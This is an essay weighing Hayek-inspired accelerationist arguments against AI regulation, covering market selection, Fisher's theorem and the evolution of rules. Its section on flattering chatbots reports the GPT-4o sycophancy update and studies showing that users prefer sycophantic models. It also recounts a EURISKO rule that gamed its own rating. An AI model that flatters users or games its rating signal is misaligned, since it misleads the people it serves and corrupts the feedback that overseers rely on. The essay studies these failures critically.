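Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas", so that the best ideas win. But selection by itself favours whatever ideas spread, whether or not they are the best. Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to the philosopher Nick Land, another of his patron saints. In *No Exit Opportunities* (2024), an essay for the journal American Affairs, the political scientist Henry Farrell points out that Andreessen leaves out Land's forecast that the machine would devour human individuality and perhaps the human race. To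 reject that forecast, Andreessen needs an argument about what buyers know and what they can refuse, which the knowledge problem doesn't provide.

### Predicting a good outcome for an unpredictable system

Verdon and bayeslord say that society is so chaotic that accurate control is practically impossible. They also say that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored", and that we needn't worry about highly intelligent systems without consciousness because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Verdon told Lex Fridman in a 2023 interview, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, that according to the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically". Andreessen expects an upward spiral that never ends. These confident predictions about the whole future look inconsistent with the claim that officials can't foresee the effects of one regulation.

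Accelerationists can reply that they expect progress in general without knowing which inventions will bring it. Similarly, we can predict that heating a sealed tank of gas will raise the pressure without predicting the path of any single molecule. Hayek reasoned this way when he said that competition improves the prospects of unspecified people, although nobody can foresee its particular results.

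This removes the contradiction, but if general forecasts are legitimate, regulators may make them too. An insurer that can't predict which house will burn down can still sensibly require smoke alarms in all of them. Similarly, a regulator that can't predict which AI model will cause an accident can still expect fewer accidents if every developer tests for certain dangers. Premise 2 is therefore a strong objection to detailed direction but a much weaker one to general rules.

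The forecast also needs different evidence for "grander" than for "better". England's physics, if Verdon applies it correctly, might predict which arrangements of matter are likely. But only someone who already accepts captured energy as the measure of good can conclude that those arrangements are good. Andreessen relies more on history, particularly a few hundred years of rising living standards. That is serious evidence, but it comes from economies in which people did the buying and selling and governments regulated medicines, aircraft and banks.

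### A few large companies

Premise 4 requires many independent attempts, but only a few large companies train the most capable AI models. Inside each company, managers decide which projects get the chips, much as a ministry would. Andreessen himself once endorsed a similar remark by the investor Peter Thiel. Input's *The binary delusions of Netscape venture capitalist future publisher Marc Andreessen* quotes the remark, which calls AI "in some sense a left wing idea" because it involves centralized machines making decisions from the top down.

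Hayek never objected to planning inside a company, so such planning does not by itself undermine the argument. The argument depends on how many companies make independent bets, whether newcomers can enter, and whether customers can leave. In the earlier example, reducing the number of laboratories from 20 to five lowers the chance of a success from 88 to 41 percent. If all five try the same method, the chance falls to 10 percent, the same as under the central authority.

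Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities, because whoever is far ahead could predict and dominate everyone else. His example in 2026 was Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. He thought that Anthropic's recent trouble with the American government would not have arisen if its rivals OpenAI and xAI had also had models of that class. He recommends rival laboratories, AI hardware that people own themselves, and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He admits that open source isn't perfect. A hospital can switch to an open model somewhat behind the best if its supplier doubles the price, but such a model does little about the danger Verdon puts first, a company that can do things nobody else can.

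Accelerationists can also point out that thousands of businesses build products on the few leading models. Finding out what AI is good for may therefore be decentralized even if training the models is not. This is a strong reply, and it matches the part of Hayek's case that applies best to AI. But it supports competition among uses of AI, and leaves open whether anyone should regulate the companies that train the models.

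Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, but Farrell observes that Silicon Valley is fond of monopoly. Thiel said that competition is for losers and told his students to look for monopolies to build, and venture capitalists hope that the start-ups they fund will profitably dominate a market. Andreessen Horowitz has criticized big incumbents, tacitly including Microsoft and OpenAI, for seeking regulations that would keep newcomers out. A costly licence could have that effect, but this doesn't show that concentration would disappear without regulation.

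The AI company Thinking Machines has used Hayek to argue against centralized AI. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on the company, which cited him for the view that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting. The economics blogger DBx (2026) reproduces the passage. The company added that gathering knowledge for a centralized intelligence "faces the same challenge". If the company is right, the knowledge problem is also a reason to doubt that one laboratory's model could serve everybody well.

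### Farrell's criticism and Pethokoukis's defence

In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), Farrell called the manifesto more a creed than a political document, and counted 113 uses of "we believe". The blog post *Progress is good* quotes a harsher passage, where he calls the manifesto a prosperity gospel for venture capitalists, in which profits and progress point in exactly the same direction.

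The phrase "religion of the engineers" comes from Hayek. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, his essay for The Economist, Farrell explains that Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian of two centuries ago, wanted a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the progress of science. Hayek gleefully described how the new faith collapsed into feuding sects. Farrell thinks today's techno-optimists have the same religion, except that they worship markets and AI instead of the state.

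This is hard to dispute as a description of the manifesto's tone, but it is weaker as an objection to the argument, because Saint-Simon wanted a council to direct science and Andreessen wants nobody to direct it. Farrell's complaint that a business model is being presented as a philosophy is also weaker as an objection to the argument. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and would profit if governments took his advice, which is a reason to check his premises carefully, but they may still be true. Farrell doesn't accuse him of cynicism, and sees genuine idealism in the movement.

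Farrell's better objection is that free markets require a state that is both powerful and constrained, and that technological progress depends on fragile political arrangements. He draws on Ernest Gellner and Douglass North, two scholars of how modern societies arose. If he is right, people who disagree with Silicon Valley about regulation are taking part in the kind of politics that keeps markets open, rather than opposing progress as Andreessen's list of enemies suggests. The objection leaves the ignorance claim intact but undermines the step from premise 5 to the conclusion, because competition always takes place under some set of laws that someone has to choose.

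James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, defended the manifesto in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023). Gizmodo journalist Lucas Ropek had dismissed the manifesto as bad libertarian economics, citing its claim that productivity growth is the main driver of rising wages and new jobs. Pethokoukis replied that this claim is just economics, and quoted Paul Krugman, who is not a libertarian, on how much productivity matters in the long run. If a country keeps adding machines or workers and nothing else changes, each addition eventually yields less. Long-run growth, which raises incomes, therefore has to come from better technology.

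He is right about this, and critics who deny it are attacking the wrong claim. But his defence is compatible with a good deal of steering. He gives government a big role in funding basic research that businesses neglect, and mainly asks it not to protect established companies from newcomers. Technology has made people richer, but we can't infer from that whether a safety test for AI models would make them poorer. One reader commented that he agreed completely about growth, but that not every human problem is about growth and something has to guard against a catastrophe.

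### The case against a pause

The argument is now part of a political fight over whether to slow AI down. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a 2023 podcast episode about the manifesto. In April it published *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), in which Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, debate whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. The debate's page also advertises an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

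When one of Hsu's colleagues asked Verdon about a global pause in 2026, he said that even if America and China made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there is too much to gain. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons because, he said, they only destroy, whereas the remedy for harmful uses of AI is better AI. His answer relied little on Hayek's argument about knowledge.

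Earlier in the conversation, Hsu argued, and Verdon agreed, that controlling AI would take a world government, because any country left out of an agreement, such as Singapore, would keep building and win. Whoever ran that government, Hsu said, would control everyone else. Verdon added that centralized power attracts people who want it for themselves, and that the authorities would have to watch every person building a computer in a basement.

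This argument is about power and would hold even if the authority knew everything, while Hayek's argument about knowledge would hold even if the authority were perfectly honest. They support each other, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The first step of Hsu's argument is also hard to reconcile with the concentration of the industry. While only a few companies can train the leading models, an agreement among the countries where they operate would cover most of the training that matters. Training in basements becomes a problem later, if training gets cheap enough, and a long ban would then have to reach ever smaller computers.

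Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, makes a more moderate case for waiting. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse first and the government is supposed to respond to it. He still considers AI's use in bioweapon research a real threat, and worries about imbalances of power if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. His position resembles Hayek's in putting experience before rules, but it only works for harms that leave time to react.

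Verdon set out to build a counterweight to the people worried about AI, so that governments would not over-regulate it. He told Hsu's colleague that "we won", at least for now, and described the Trump administration's AI policy so far as good and leaning towards deregulation.

Verdon said he used to want pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because only a little information can reach the top, only a little control should come back down. His model is the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which in his telling makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. By that standard a short general rule for AI could be acceptable, and Verdon allows that there may be room for some regulation. But he doesn't think any current proposal has the right scope, and he prefers no regulation until people understand how the technology works. Someone who wants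 a pause could give the same reason for stopping, so ignorance about AI doesn't settle which side should have to wait. Pethokoukis is at least explicit that the burden of proof lies with whoever defends the status quo.

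## When success in a market tracks human welfare

Even if competition discovers things that no planner could, that doesn't explain why its winners should be good for people. The best explanation starts with voluntary exchange. A company that sells an AI translation service can't make anyone pay for it. It earns money only from people who expect the service to be worth more to them than its price, and it needs their money to stay in business. If buyers are usually right about what they will get, the companies that last will be those that benefit their customers, even if the owners care only about profit.

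### Profit as a filter

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profit could work as a filter even if nobody in business could predict the future. He thought "maximize profits" was useless advice under uncertainty, because every choice has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. But firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make a loss, whatever their managers were thinking.

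His illustration is thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though no traveller planned anything. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded on that road can drive on, and the traffic pattern changes although nobody has changed course.

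This supports Hayek's view that an order can work without anyone understanding it. But the travellers end up wherever there is petrol, which in a market corresponds to customers' money. The argument therefore implies only that the surviving firms will be those whose conduct brings in money. It does not establish whether that conduct benefits the customers.

Alchian was also careful not to give survivors too much credit. Profit goes to whoever does better than the actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Luck also matters, which he illustrated with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a long time may likewise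 just have been lucky, and we can't tell without knowing how many companies started.

### Trade and predation

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, offer a reason to expect that what brings in money also benefits people. They wanted to know whether computer programs that buy and sell services from one another could evolve to do useful work, so they compared markets with biological ecosystems. Both involve variation and selection, so any difference in the behaviour they reward must come from their rules. To work out what a set of rules rewards, Miller and Drexler looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which are behaviours that no rare alternative can displace once they are common.

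Their simplest case is a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. In each round, two programs chose whether to cooperate or cheat. They got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 point each if both cheated. If only one cheated, it got 5 points and the other got none. A program scores more by cheating in any single round, but each pair played about 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's last move.

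Axelrod also simulated what would happen if a program's score determined how many copies of it played in the next generation. The cheats multiplied by exploiting programs that always cooperated, then died out once there were none left to exploit. However, Miller and Drexler point out that a cheat could have won the original tournament if enough of the entrants had been easy to exploit.

In nature, animals can take what they need by force. Predators evolve better teeth, prey evolve better armour, and both use up resources in the arms race. Plants have arms races too. Trees put much of their energy into growing trunks to reach light before their neighbours do. A low carpet of grass or moss could store that energy as sugar or starch instead.

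In a market that bars force, one participant can get another's goods only by offering something the other would rather have. A participant who gives everything away soon has nothing left. So trade is the strategy that survives, and both sides expect it to leave them better off. As a sign of this, Miller and Drexler note that sellers advertise and buyers look for shops, whereas prey avoid predators. Rival sellers do hurt each other, but they do so by competing to serve customers.

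This is a much better argument for the welfare claim than an appeal to natural selection, because it explains why a particular set of rules would reward mutual benefit. It also makes the claim depend on someone enforcing those rules. Miller and Drexler called their market idealized and described many of their conclusions as hypotheses to test. They thought software designers could make theft impossible, whereas human markets have to rely on police and courts.

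### What the link depends on

The argument from voluntary exchange needs five conditions:

1. Nobody can profit from force or fraud.
2. Buyers can judge what they get.
3. Whoever harms third parties has to pay for the harm.
4. Rivals can enter the market.
5. The money that decides who survives comes, in the end, from people.

Fraud is harder to rule out than theft. An official who wanted to prevent all of it would have to understand every promise any seller might make, which Miller and Drexler thought was impossible even in a market made of software. They relied on wary buyers instead. Fraudulent sellers do well at first, but trusting buyers lose money to them, so wary buyers come to make up more of the market and the frauds run out of customers. Magazines such as Consumer Reports make it easier to be wary by checking products for many buyers at once. Relying on wary buyers works badly when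 checking is expensive, when people buy only once, or when sellers can escape their reputations, as someone could by selling a worthless AI cancer test under a new name every month.

Wariness also does little to protect buyers from a seller who keeps every promise, such as the owner of an honest slot machine. Buyers can judge some products much more easily than others. A tourist who uses an AI system to translate a menu learns whether the translation was right when the food arrives, but a student who has it write her essays may not realize for years what she failed to learn.

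Even when buyers judge products perfectly, a product that harms third parties can still sell. Suppose a shop pays $50 for an AI system that writes fake reviews. The shop makes an extra $200, and shoppers lose $400 by buying worse products. The shop and the seller of the system both want the deal. If the seller had to compensate the shoppers, it would need to charge at least $400, and the shop would refuse. Miller and Drexler expected software markets to largely avoid this problem, because processor time, memory and bandwidth can all have owners who charge for their use. Those charges protect programs from one another, but they don't protect shoppers from fake reviews.

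A seller without rivals only has to offer something better than nothing. Suppose a school would pay up to $100 per pupil for a tutoring system that costs $20 to supply. A single seller can charge $95, or let the quality slip until the system is barely worth the price. The school still gains a little, so profit and benefit are still linked, but very weakly. Several sellers with similar costs would push the price towards $20, and the school would get most of the benefit.

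The condition about money is the least obvious one. Miller and Drexler illustrate it with EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that consisted of rules of thumb. The rules created and rated other rules, and higher-rated rules got more computing time. One rule, which Miller and Drexler compared to a parasite, reached the top rating just by listing itself as a creator of anything that other rules rated highly. Their solution was a currency that the rules could not create for themselves. A circle of rules that only rewarded each other would still have to pay for computing time, so it would run out of money unless somebody outside bought its services. In a market that uses real dollars, the outside buyer is ultimately a person.

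Market success tracks human welfare less closely when a company runs for years on money from investors hoping for later profits, and it would stop tracking welfare among AI agents that kept their earnings and spent them on one another. Even when market success does track welfare, it reflects people's interests only in proportion to what they can spend.

All five conditions are matters of degree, and they hold well enough for most everyday goods. Miller and Drexler observe that newspapers report the occasional large fraud but ignore the enormous daily trade in cereal, soap and petrol that leaves customers satisfied. The conditions also hold well enough for an AI system that transcribes meetings, but not for one that gives marriage advice, because the customer can't easily tell good advice from bad.

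### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* infers from Fisher's theorem that markets with more variety are better at finding "utility". The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, shows what this inference leaves out.

Suppose AI agents of several types spread by copying. Let *w* be an agent's fitness, counted as the number of agents it becomes in the next round, and let *z* be any other trait, such as how much welfare it gives its users. If every copy is exact, each type's share of the population gets multiplied by its *w* divided by the mean *w*. It follows that

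Change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w*

Cov stands for covariance, which is the mean of *w* times *z*, minus the mean of *w* times the mean of *z*. It is positive if fitter agents tend to have more of the trait and negative if they tend to have less. The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of *w* with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so the equation turns into a version of Fisher's theorem:

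Change in mean *w* = Var(*w*) / mean *w*

Mean fitness cannot fall under these assumptions, because a variance is never negative. In the earlier example, one customer-service program solves subscribers' problems and the other hides the cancellation page. If companies copy the second more often, mean welfare can fall even though mean fitness does not.

| | Fitness | Share before | Share after | Welfare per agent | Welfare if reversed |
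|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves problems | 1.0 | 50% | 45.5% | 10 | 4 |
| Hides cancellation | 1.2 | 50% | 54.5% | 4 | 10 |
| Mean before | 1.100 | | | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Mean after | 1.109 | | | 6.73 | 7.27 |

The variance of fitness is 0.01, so mean fitness rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. The mean of *w* times *z* is 7.4 and the product of their means is 7.7, so the covariance is −0.3 and mean welfare falls by 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. After ten rounds, mean fitness has risen to 1.17 and mean welfare has fallen to 4.83.

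The last column shows the benign case, in which the program that spreads faster is also the better one. For example, it might have a more useful feature in place of the hidden page. Fitness rises exactly as before, but now welfare rises too. Someone who could observe only which programs were spreading could not tell the two cases apart.

These are averages per agent. If 100 agents became 110 and all the extra copies served new people, total welfare in the harmful case would rise from 700 to 740. A lower average means lower total welfare when the copies compete for the same customers, as they do in a market that has stopped growing.

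Covariance also depends on how much the agents differ. For a given correlation between fitness and welfare, doubling the spread of fitness doubles the covariance. The variety that Verdon and bayeslord want to protect therefore makes welfare change faster, for better or for worse. This variety helps if the five conditions hold well enough to make the covariance positive.

Fisher's theorem is also a limited description of progress, because it covers sorting among existing variants but not the discovery of new ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives it for types whose fitness stays constant and that never mutate. Under these assumptions, sorting uses up variety, and mean fitness rises only until the fittest types in the original population have displaced all the others.

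New variants come from inexact copying. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the full Price equation accounts for this with a transmission term, in addition to the selection term. Transmission can also go wrong in markets, as when a company imitating a successful rival copies its slogans but misses whatever made the product good.

Mean fitness can even fall. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, it rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness only under very restrictive conditions, because a type's fitness may depend on how common the other types are. Suppose the program with fitness 1.2 owes its advantage to aggressive advertising. As it spreads, its advertisements compete with one another and its fitness drops to 1.1, while the other program loses customers and drops to 0.95. Mean fitness then falls from 1.10 to 1.03.

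*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) credits Price with working out what Fisher meant by his theorem. Fisher was describing only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from selection, judged by the population's initial state. The theorem is exact on that reading, but it doesn't imply that the average participant ends up fitter, let alone that customers end up happier.

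### Flattering chatbots

Whether the covariance is positive in a real market is an empirical question, and AI chatbots provide some evidence. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with its users or flatters them too much. Sycophancy may please users, and so help the product spread, without making them better off.

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Training makes a model more likely to give responses that earn high ratings, which come from other systems and data. The update added a rating based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together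 weakened the main rating, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users who got the update seemed to like it. The standard tests looked good too, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the users' approval. The company later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

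So user approval acted as a filter twice, once on the model's responses and once on the whole update, and sycophancy passed both times. This selection happened inside one company, with no sales at stake, but a market that rewarded the same signal would also have favored sycophancy. The episode doesn't show how much harm the update did, which would take an experiment to measure.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for sycophancy on thousands of requests for advice. The models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more than people did. One set of 2,000 requests came from an internet forum where other members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of those cases on average.

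They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the more realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people read an invented conflict and a single AI response, and the effects on judgement were larger.

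This is close to the harmful case in the table, since the version people would return to also made them less willing to make up. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after a conversation and did not check whether people later apologized. In some of the real conflicts, the participant may also have been right, so apologizing would have been a mistake.

A later set of experiments followed people for longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. The longest randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Over that time, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction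 with their real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. Their preference for getting advice from close friends and family rather than the chatbot also weakened.

The difference in satisfaction is a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in people's general mood, how much time they spent with others, how understood they felt by other people, or how humble they were about their own opinions. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical agreement was likely to be harmful, so the average conversation with a chatbot may do less harm. They think small effects could still add up across hundreds of millions of users.

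In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

A Hayekian can object that feeling understood is a real benefit, and that researchers should not decide its worth for other people. Users disagree about this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5 percent of users' discussions of ChatGPT and positive feelings in about 10 percent. Some users valued the emotional support, while another said that flattery had convinced him his project would succeed, with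 severe consequences. The objection is a good reason not to count every flattering answer as harm. It works less well for this man, because he wanted to know whether his project would succeed, and by his own account the flattery misled him.

### Whether buyers learn and rivals respond

Defenders of markets can reply that markets correct such failures over time, as buyers find out which products disappoint them and rivals offer something better. On this view the GPT-4o episode is a success story. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough of how people were using the model to change its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also connects the reversal to dissatisfied users. A licensing agency would have been unlikely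 to act so fast.

The company also promised to consider blocking a release over a model's personality, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to expert testers even when users react well. This is correction by trial and error, but the correction is to trust customers' immediate approval less. Managers had to decide that this approval was misleading them and act against it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers generally have little incentive to do so, because sycophancy keeps people using the product.

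The April update was also extreme enough for people to notice, and milder flattery is harder to catch. Competition had not removed the problem when Cheng and colleagues surveyed 11 models from seven competing developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

The three-week study gives some evidence that users do not learn to recognize flattery for themselves, since their ratings should have fallen if they had. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, even though it remembered nothing between conversations, and they kept rating it as more helpful than users of the other chatbots rated theirs.

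However, those users couldn't switch, and the 500 who could choose had exchanged only a few messages with each version. Neither group had long to see how the advice turned out. Some would surely learn if they lost a friend by following it, but they would have to connect the loss with the chatbot without ever seeing what different advice would have led to.

Competition still has one clear advantage, because a market with several styles of chatbot can also serve the other 45.4 percent, who preferred a neutral or challenging one. But Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a choice of styles will be enough, since so many people choose the flattering one. They expect most of the remedy to come from changing the models.

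A public authority wouldn't necessarily choose better. Miller and Drexler applied the same reasoning to governments as to firms. Politicians who win votes stay in office and agencies that secure larger budgets grow, whatever the people in them intend. A policy that harms voters can win an election, just as an answer that harms users can get a thumbs-up. A regulator who wanted to limit sycophancy would need a measure of it that doesn't depend on what users like. The experiments suggest that researchers can build at least a rough one for personal advice by comparing a model's answers with human judgements and checking what people do afterwards.

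## Whether orders that evolve without a designer are good ones

The conditions that tie profit to human welfare depend on rules, such as those against theft and fraud. Hayek thought that inherited law and morals contain what earlier generations learned by trial and error, often without realizing it, so people should be slow to replace them with rules they have reasoned out for themselves. This is separate from his argument about prices, which concerns knowledge that living people hold. If the argument about rules holds for AI, it is a reason to let rules for AI grow out of practice instead of writing them in advance.

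### How rules spread, according to Hayek

Hayek set out the theory most fully in the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (three volumes, 1973–1979) and in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He distinguished learnt rules from instincts, which people inherit biologically, and from plans, which they work out by reasoning.

In Hayek's account, people first lived in small bands, and their instincts to share with members and distrust strangers suited that life. Then a few individuals broke their band's customs. As Caldwell (2000) recounts in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, Hayek's examples include bartering with outsiders, claiming land as private property, competing with fellow craftsmen and lending money at interest. They did this for their own advantage, without knowing whether the group would gain. Groups that gained grew and took in outsiders, while groups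 with worse rules declined or copied the better ones.

Suppose custom in one valley lets anyone short of grain take some from a neighbour's store, and custom in the next valley forbids it. The first custom is kinder in a bad month. But families in the second valley have more reason to plant and store grain, so their valley feeds 600 people and the first feeds 400. The stricter custom can spread even if nobody works out why it helps. Many people will still dislike it, because it forbids what they instinctively feel is right.

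For Hayek the sign of success was "the comparative increase of population and wealth" among the groups that followed a rule. That is closer to fitness than to human welfare, and he knew it. The economist Viktor Vanberg collects several blunt passages in *Darwinian paradigm, cultural evolution and human purposes* (2014). In one, Hayek denies that the results of this selection are necessarily good, any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have survived. In another, he grants that inherited rules let the human race multiply enormously but doubts whether they made individuals happier. (The philosopher W. W. Bartley edited *The Fatal Conceit* while Hayek was ill, and Caldwell thinks we will probably never know how much of it is Bartley's. Vanberg suspects Bartley's hand in the wording about cockroaches, but finds the main argument already in the earlier epilogue.)

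So this theory doesn't supply the welfare claim. Hayek drew a narrower practical conclusion, that market rules keep today's population alive and replacing them with socialist ones would kill or impoverish a large part of it. *Hayek and the Forces of History*, an essay on the book, calls this a powerful argument but says there was a potential flaw in early drafts, which went on to make population size itself the criterion of evolutionary success. The argument is powerful against abolishing private property, but not against requiring a licence for large AI models, because that wouldn't change the food supply.

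### Rules that spread without helping

*The Evolution of the Market*, another essay on Hayek's book, agrees with him that no designer could have built anything comparable to the market. But it objects that evolution favours whatever is good at getting copied, and that a thing's success at getting copied is no reason to leave it alone.

Hayek answered that market rules get copied because they support more people. The essay examines how a fast-growing group would displace a slow-growing one. It might win a war, but the larger side doesn't always win, and because armies work by command, a country with a badly run planned economy may still have an efficient army. It might take away the other group's livelihood, as when farmers enclose hunting land. But if the slow-growing group hires migrant workers from the fast-growing one, wages fall and the slow-growing group can support more people too.

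The essay suggests looking at the survival of rules instead of the survival of groups. A rule spreads if each person does better by following it, given what everyone else is doing. Suppose a village farms and fishes for itself, and a few families start selling fish to traders. They do well, and others copy them. The village may end up richer, or it may fish until no fish are left. Trading spreads in both cases, because each sale benefits the buyer and the seller. A rule can therefore spread without benefiting the group that follows it, just as a virus can spread without benefiting the people it infects.

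The essay adds that markets probably do support larger populations, but that we need separate evidence to show it and can't infer it from the fact that markets evolved. The objection is hard for a Hayekian to answer, because imitation is part of Hayek's own mechanism. It also applies to AI. If a company saves money by letting AI agents negotiate its contracts, competitors will copy it whether or not the practice is good for the country.

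### The dispute over group selection

Hayek could answer the objection if competition between groups reliably removed the rules that harm those groups. Biologists call this kind of competition group selection, and for decades most of them thought it was too weak to matter.

*The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) recounts an argument against group selection that the biologist George Williams published in 1966. A bird that calls out when it sees a predator helps its flock but puts itself in danger. A flock with many callers does better than one with few, but within each flock, silent birds survive more often than callers, so calling should die out.

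Suppose, for example, that one flock has 80 callers and 20 silent birds, and another has 20 callers and 80 silent birds. In the first flock, each caller leaves 1.4 descendants and each silent bird 1.6. In the second, which gets fewer warnings, they leave 0.7 and 0.9. Callers fall from 80 to 78 percent of the first flock and from 20 to 16 percent of the second, yet they rise from 50 to 55 percent of all the birds because the first flock grows faster. But if the flocks stay separate and neither dies out or splits, the silent birds will eventually take over both.

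According to *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory*, selection among groups can shape human genes only if some groups die out and people don't move between groups. The second condition is implausible, since conquerors usually took captives into their own group. Selection among groups can shape culture without either condition, because migrants can learn the local rules even though they keep their genes, and a group can replace a bad rule with a neighbour's better one without anybody dying. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson revived the idea of cultural group selection in a 1985 book, and researchers in several fields now accept some form of it.

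Hayek's view of group selection has held up better than his critics expected. He said that it might matter little in biology and still be decisive for culture. But even if his theory is true, it implies only that rules which help groups compete tend to spread. Such a rule can make a group larger and richer at the expense of its slaves or the neighbours it conquers.

The competition may also be too weak to remove bad rules. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a broadly sympathetic essay, points out that harmful rules can last for hundreds or even thousands of years when all the rival groups are equally weak. It concludes that people should use reason to examine proposed changes, which could spare them the "hard test of group selection", in which a society that fails declines or disappears.

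### Which rules a market runs on

In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), Vanberg pointed out that a market is always people trading under particular rules, whether custom or the state enforces them, so there is no "market as such". The fact that a rule evolved doesn't settle whether it is good.

Slavery is the clearest example of a bad order that evolved without a designer. Gus diZerega, a political theorist who builds on Hayek, discusses it in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science* (2025). The American South before the Civil War had a free market in human beings. An owner could legally kill his pig but not his slave, so even this market depended on a detailed set of rights. The common law, which judges built up case by case over centuries, accepted slavery for a long time. Buying and selling slaves would never have shown that nobody should own them, because the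 slaves had no say in the price.

diZerega argues that the market can only determine how people exchange rights, and that something else has to define the rights. He gives the present example of personal data. If people had owned the data about themselves from the beginning, technology companies would have had to pay for it and the web would look very different. He adds the dispute over AI companies that use other people's work without paying. Trade could reveal what a novelist's books are worth as training material, but only after someone has decided whether she may refuse.

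### Hayek's room for reform

A Hayekian can reply that Hayek never told people to accept whatever evolves. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2026) reproduces his remark that law is "neither an unalterable fact of nature, nor a product of intellectual design". A section of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* is titled "Why grown law requires correction by legislation". In *The Fatal Conceit* he allowed that people may use reason to criticize and even reject traditional institutions, provided they do so cautiously and piecemeal.

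He even accepted direct commands in an emergency. He wrote that a government may temporarily have to organize society like a single enterprise if an enemy, an outbreak of violence or a natural disaster threatens the whole order. He knew that governments have always used emergencies as a pretext for eroding liberty, so he wanted the assembly that declares an emergency to hand the special powers to another body. The assembly could then only restrict or revoke those powers. An AI accident could in principle be such an emergency, but the rule would stop an AI regulator from both declaring an emergency and taking charge of it.

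On this reading, there is a presumption in favour of tradition, and reformers have to show that their proposals don't depend on knowledge nobody can have. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* accepts that this test is sound and would have prevented some disastrous experiments, but finds it too general to help with most of the small changes that governments debate. For instance, the test gives little guidance on whether to limit self-copying by AI systems.

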